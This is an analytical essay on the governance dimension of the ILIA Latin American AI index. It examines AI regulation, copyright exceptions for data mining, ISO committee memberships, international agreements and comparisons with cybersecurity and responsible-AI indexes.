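ECLAC shares some of Soto and Durán's impatience with the region's debates about regulation. It warns that regulating without infrastructure or support for talent will deepen existing gaps, according to TeleSemana's *Gobernanza de la IA en América Latina* (2026). Belaich's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that at the launch of the index's 2026 edition, ECLAC's executive secretary, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, called for data, talent, management skills and policies that help organizations use AI.

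The index offers no real evidence that AI laws have slowed adoption in Latin America. Only two countries had such a law in 2025. El Salvador's was a few months old, and both laws set out to promote AI. Badly designed rules could still plausibly slow adoption, especially for small companies that cannot afford lawyers. A shortage of computing power or skilled staff is not in itself an argument against regulation, since imported AI systems can harm people in a country that builds none of its own.

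The digital rights organization Derechos Digitales warns of a trend toward fragmented regulation. Its *Hacia dónde va la regulación de la IA en la región* examines recent lawmaking in Brazil, Colombia and Peru, including which subjects reach the public agenda and which do not. Rizzo (2026), in *Regulación de la IA en América Latina*, describes corporate pressure and a reliance on criminal law as threats to human rights.

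These concerns are compatible with ECLAC's. A legislature can debate AI for years and still produce only a few narrow provisions, leaving companies uncertain about their duties and citizens without general protection. Colombia's penalty for impersonation with AI may be a good law, but it does not help someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm. ILIA's scale does not measure fragmentation, because a country with a dozen overlapping bills scores 50, the same as a country with one coherent bill.

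According to TeleSemana, the 2026 edition also reports that the lack of specific regulation on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, limits the training of AI models in the region and makes it more expensive. Without a clear copyright exception, developers risk lawsuits or have to negotiate access. The developers of Latam-GPT, a language model for the region, trained it on data they obtained through agreements, which limited its scale. The 2026 edition therefore proposes rules that meet the needs of research.

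CENIA leads the Latam-GPT project, so it knows this problem firsthand and would also benefit from the change. Authors and publishers could reasonably object that a broad exception would let developers use their work without paying. An exception limited to research would be easier to defend, but less useful to companies that want to build commercial models.

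## International participation, and how other indexes rank the same countries

Governments also influence AI rules outside their own borders by helping to write technical standards and signing up to common principles. ILIA's International Engagement subdimension measures this work and makes up a fifth of the governance score. It is the simple average of two indicators, one covering membership of two committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the other covering international agreements and bodies.

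| Country | ISO committees | Agreements and bodies | International Engagement | Points added to governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Peru | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Colombia | 75 | 100 | 87.5 | 17.5 |
| Mexico | 75 | 100 | 87.5 | 17.5 |
| Argentina | 50 | 100 | 75 | 15 |
| Costa Rica | 50 | 100 | 75 | 15 |
| Chile | 25 | 100 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Uruguay | 25 | 100 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
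| Regional average | 36.84 | 92.11 | 64.47 | 12.9 |

All eight countries have full marks for agreements, so the differences between them come entirely from ISO.

### Most of Brazil's lead over Chile comes from two ISO committees

The first committee, SC 42, writes standards for AI. Its projects have covered how organizations manage AI systems, how developers deal with unwanted bias, and how people oversee automated decisions. The second, SC 27, covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy. ISO standards are voluntary, but they can become hard to avoid once laws or large customers refer to them.

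The published scores are consistent with 50 points for each committee in which a country is a participating member and 25 for each it observes. Participating members vote on draft standards, while observers can follow the work and comment on it. Brazil and Peru participate in both committees. Colombia and Mexico participate in SC 27 and observe SC 42. Chile and Uruguay each observe one committee and participate in neither. Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Paraguay and Venezuela have no role in either.

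Brazil leads Chile by 9.7 points on governance, and 7.5 of those points come from ISO committee memberships. If Chile participated fully in both committees, its governance score would rise from 83.2 to 90.7, just behind Brazil's. Even observer status on one committee adds 2.5 governance points, compared with 1.5 for turning an AI bill into law.

The 2024 edition counted only SC 42, the AI committee. Soto and colleagues added SC 27 in 2025 and note that this explains the changes in countries' scores on the item. The addition is defensible, since AI systems depend on secure data, but cybersecurity already has its own indicator under Regulation. A country can also now score fairly well on this item without any role in SC 42, as Costa Rica, Ecuador and Panama do, with 50 points each for participating in SC 27 alone.

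The choice of committees also affects the order of countries with similar governance scores. Costa Rica currently has 77.6 points, Colombia 76.0 and Peru 74.4. This order would reverse if only the AI committee counted, with half marks for observers. Peru would still have 74.4, but Colombia would drop to about 73.5 and Costa Rica to about 72.6.

Soto and colleagues describe Argentina and the Dominican Republic as participating members of both committees, which should earn each country 100 points, as it does for Brazil and Peru. But each scored 50, which fits a country that observes both committees. The description is probably wrong, since elsewhere the text lists only Brazil and Peru as full members of both. If it were right, each country's governance score should be 5 points higher.

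### Membership is a weak measure of influence

Soto and colleagues call the region's limited role at ISO a "regional silence". They argue that other countries will define standards that Latin America must later adopt, and that these may not suit its infrastructure or cultures. They recommend getting more of the region's experts onto ISO committees.

The list of people who run SC 42 supports this concern. A summary of the committee's work by its parent body, JTC 1 (2024), lists 17 leadership positions, held by people from the standards bodies of 11 countries, none of them in Latin America or the Caribbean. The United States provides the chair and, according to ISO, the secretariat. These positions are not reserved for the richest countries, since a South African expert helps lead a joint group with ISO's committee on language and terminology, a subject on which Latin America would have plenty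 to contribute.

Brazil and Peru therefore have perfect scores for participation without holding any of these positions. They may have sent useful comments or experts, but ILIA's data cannot show this. A better measure would count the experts a country sends to working groups, the comments it submits and the drafts its experts edit. Collecting this information for 19 countries would take more work than checking a membership list, but probably not much more than reviewing their AI strategies.

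Formal membership still has some value. Each participating country has one vote, so Uruguay's would count as much as China's. ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members of SC 42 in December 2020. The countries in ILIA would be a large bloc by comparison if they all joined and agreed on what they wanted. But voting on a finished draft is less useful than helping to write it, which takes people with the time and technical knowledge to attend the meetings.

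Soto and colleagues suggest that the countries most active at ISO have large populations and economies, and that Chile and Uruguay are rich enough to do more despite their small populations. Size is at best a partial explanation, because Argentina is larger than Peru but has half its score.

Chile's role in SC 42 also depends on its ISO member, the Instituto Nacional de Normalización, which ISO describes as a private foundation that a state development agency created in 1973. A government that wants a larger role may therefore need to persuade, and probably fund, an organization outside the ministry responsible for AI policy. Chile's low score may reflect the priorities and budget of its standards body more than its government's interest in AI.

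### Almost every country gets full marks for international agreements

The second indicator gives a country 50 points for joining one international initiative and 100 for joining two or more. Soto and colleagues name five:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries
- the Santiago Declaration, a non-binding statement on ethical AI that governments from the region agreed at a meeting in Chile in 2023
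- the Ibero-American Data Protection Network
- the Open Government Partnership, which promotes transparency and public participation
- the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.

The ILIA reports that all 19 countries subscribe to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. If this counts as one initiative, as the scores suggest, every country starts with 50 points and needs only one more initiative to get full marks. All except Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela do. Argentina belongs to all the initiatives in the review but scores the same as a country that belongs to two.

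With the cap set at two, the indicator hardly distinguishes between countries. It mostly adds the same 10 points to each country's governance score, and for Guatemala and Honduras those points are more than half of the total. There is still a reasonable case for a cap, because a scale that rewarded every signature would encourage governments to join every initiative, and Soto and colleagues worry that too many overlapping initiatives could fragment international work on AI.

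The team excludes regional coordination from the subdimension because most countries have already signed the relevant regional agreements or are about to, and because the important discussions about standards take place in bodies that extend beyond the Americas. The first reason applies almost as well to the agreements that do count. The exclusion is also inconsistent, since the subdimension counts the Santiago Declaration, which is a regional agreement.

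International Engagement leaves out regional work, which fits poorly with the advice in the 2026 edition. TeleSemana reports that the edition's central message is that no country in the region can become technologically self-sufficient alone, and that countries should build shared public goods such as Latam-GPT. The 2025 index credits a national strategy that covers regional and international cooperation, but a government would gain nothing under International Engagement for putting money and staff into a joint project.

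### The index rewards some of the symbolic compliance it criticizes

One of the main governance findings of the 2025 edition is a risk of "symbolic compliance", in which governments endorse international commitments and then do little at home. As evidence, Soto and colleagues note that nearly all the countries signed the Santiago Declaration, yet seven had no AI strategy. They add that AI investment had grown significantly in only one country and that participation in ISO's AI committee was very limited.

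The general concern is plausible, but this evidence is fairly weak. A country can take a declaration on ethics seriously without publishing a national strategy, for example by enforcing its privacy law. Investment depends heavily on private companies. Nearly every country signed, so there are too few non-signatories for a useful comparison, and it is hard to tell whether signing made any difference.

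A slightly better test is to compare ILIA's own scores for the nine countries that had a strategy in 2025 with its scores for the ten that did not.

| Average score, 2025 | Nine countries with a strategy | Ten countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements and bodies | 94.4 | 90.0 |
| ISO committees | 52.8 | 22.5 |

Membership of international agreements is almost unrelated to having a strategy, which is consistent with Soto and colleagues' argument. ISO participation is more than twice as high among countries with a strategy as among those without. One likely reason is that taking part in a committee requires more continuing effort than signing a declaration, so it is a better sign that a government has people working on the subject. The gap could also just reflect larger economies and better-funded public institutions. With only 19 countries and a cap that hides most differences in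 membership, neither comparison can establish much about causes.

The finding raises doubts about this subdimension, half of which gives full credit for the kind of commitment that Soto and colleagues consider potentially symbolic. Eight of the ten countries without a strategy score 100 for agreements. Mexico scores 87.5 on International Engagement as a whole, well above Chile, which has had a strategy since 2021.

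A country can be active abroad and disorganized at home, so Mexico's score is not a mistake. But Soto and colleagues describe the 12 countries above 60 points on this subdimension as having inclusive, well-structured decision-making and effectively implemented policies. Neither indicator measures any of this, and four of the 12 (Mexico, Ecuador, Panama and El Salvador) had no AI strategy to implement.

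The example of the seven countries without a strategy is also out of date, since at most three still lack one according to TeleSemana's figure for 2026. But most of the strategies have no budget, so the same concern now applies to them. A government can publish an unfunded strategy for much the same reasons it signs a declaration.

### Chile ranks much lower on cybersecurity

Comparing ILIA with other international indexes helps check its governance ranking. The Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI) covers all 19 countries. The table shows where the six main countries rank among those 19, using GCI scores that Soto and colleagues rescaled.

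| Country | Rank on ILIA governance | Rank on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1 | 1 |
| Chile | 2 | 10 |
| Uruguay | 3 | 2 |
| Colombia | 5 | 12 |
| Peru | 6 | 5 |
| Argentina | 7 | 14 |

Brazil and Uruguay do well on both AI governance and cybersecurity. Chile and Colombia rank much lower on cybersecurity than on AI governance, while Ecuador and Mexico rank much higher, in third and fourth place.

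Both rankings can be right, because a country can be well prepared for cyberattacks without having an AI strategy, as Ecuador and Mexico show. The comparison is a good reason not to treat ILIA's governance score as a measure of how well a country manages digital technology in general. A company worried about attacks on its AI systems would learn more from the cybersecurity scores.

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) is closer to ILIA's subject. Brazil also leads the region on GIRAI's measure of AI safety, but Uruguay, which ranks third on ILIA governance, scores zero on that measure. Much of the gap is again due to method. Uruguay earns most of its ILIA governance points from its strategy, public consultation and institutions, whereas this part of GIRAI covers specific protections. The GIRAI data are also older, so they could exclude recent improvements.

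ILIA takes 6% of its governance score from the GCI and 5% from GIRAI, so neither index is fully independent of it. Soto and colleagues also thank the GIRAI team for its support. The shared data therefore creates some agreement between the rankings, but not much. Uruguay's zero on AI safety lowers its governance score by at most 2.5 points. Replacing Brazil's rescaled 100 on the same item with its original GIRAI score of 46.3 would lower its governance score by 1.3 points, and Brazil would still rank first.
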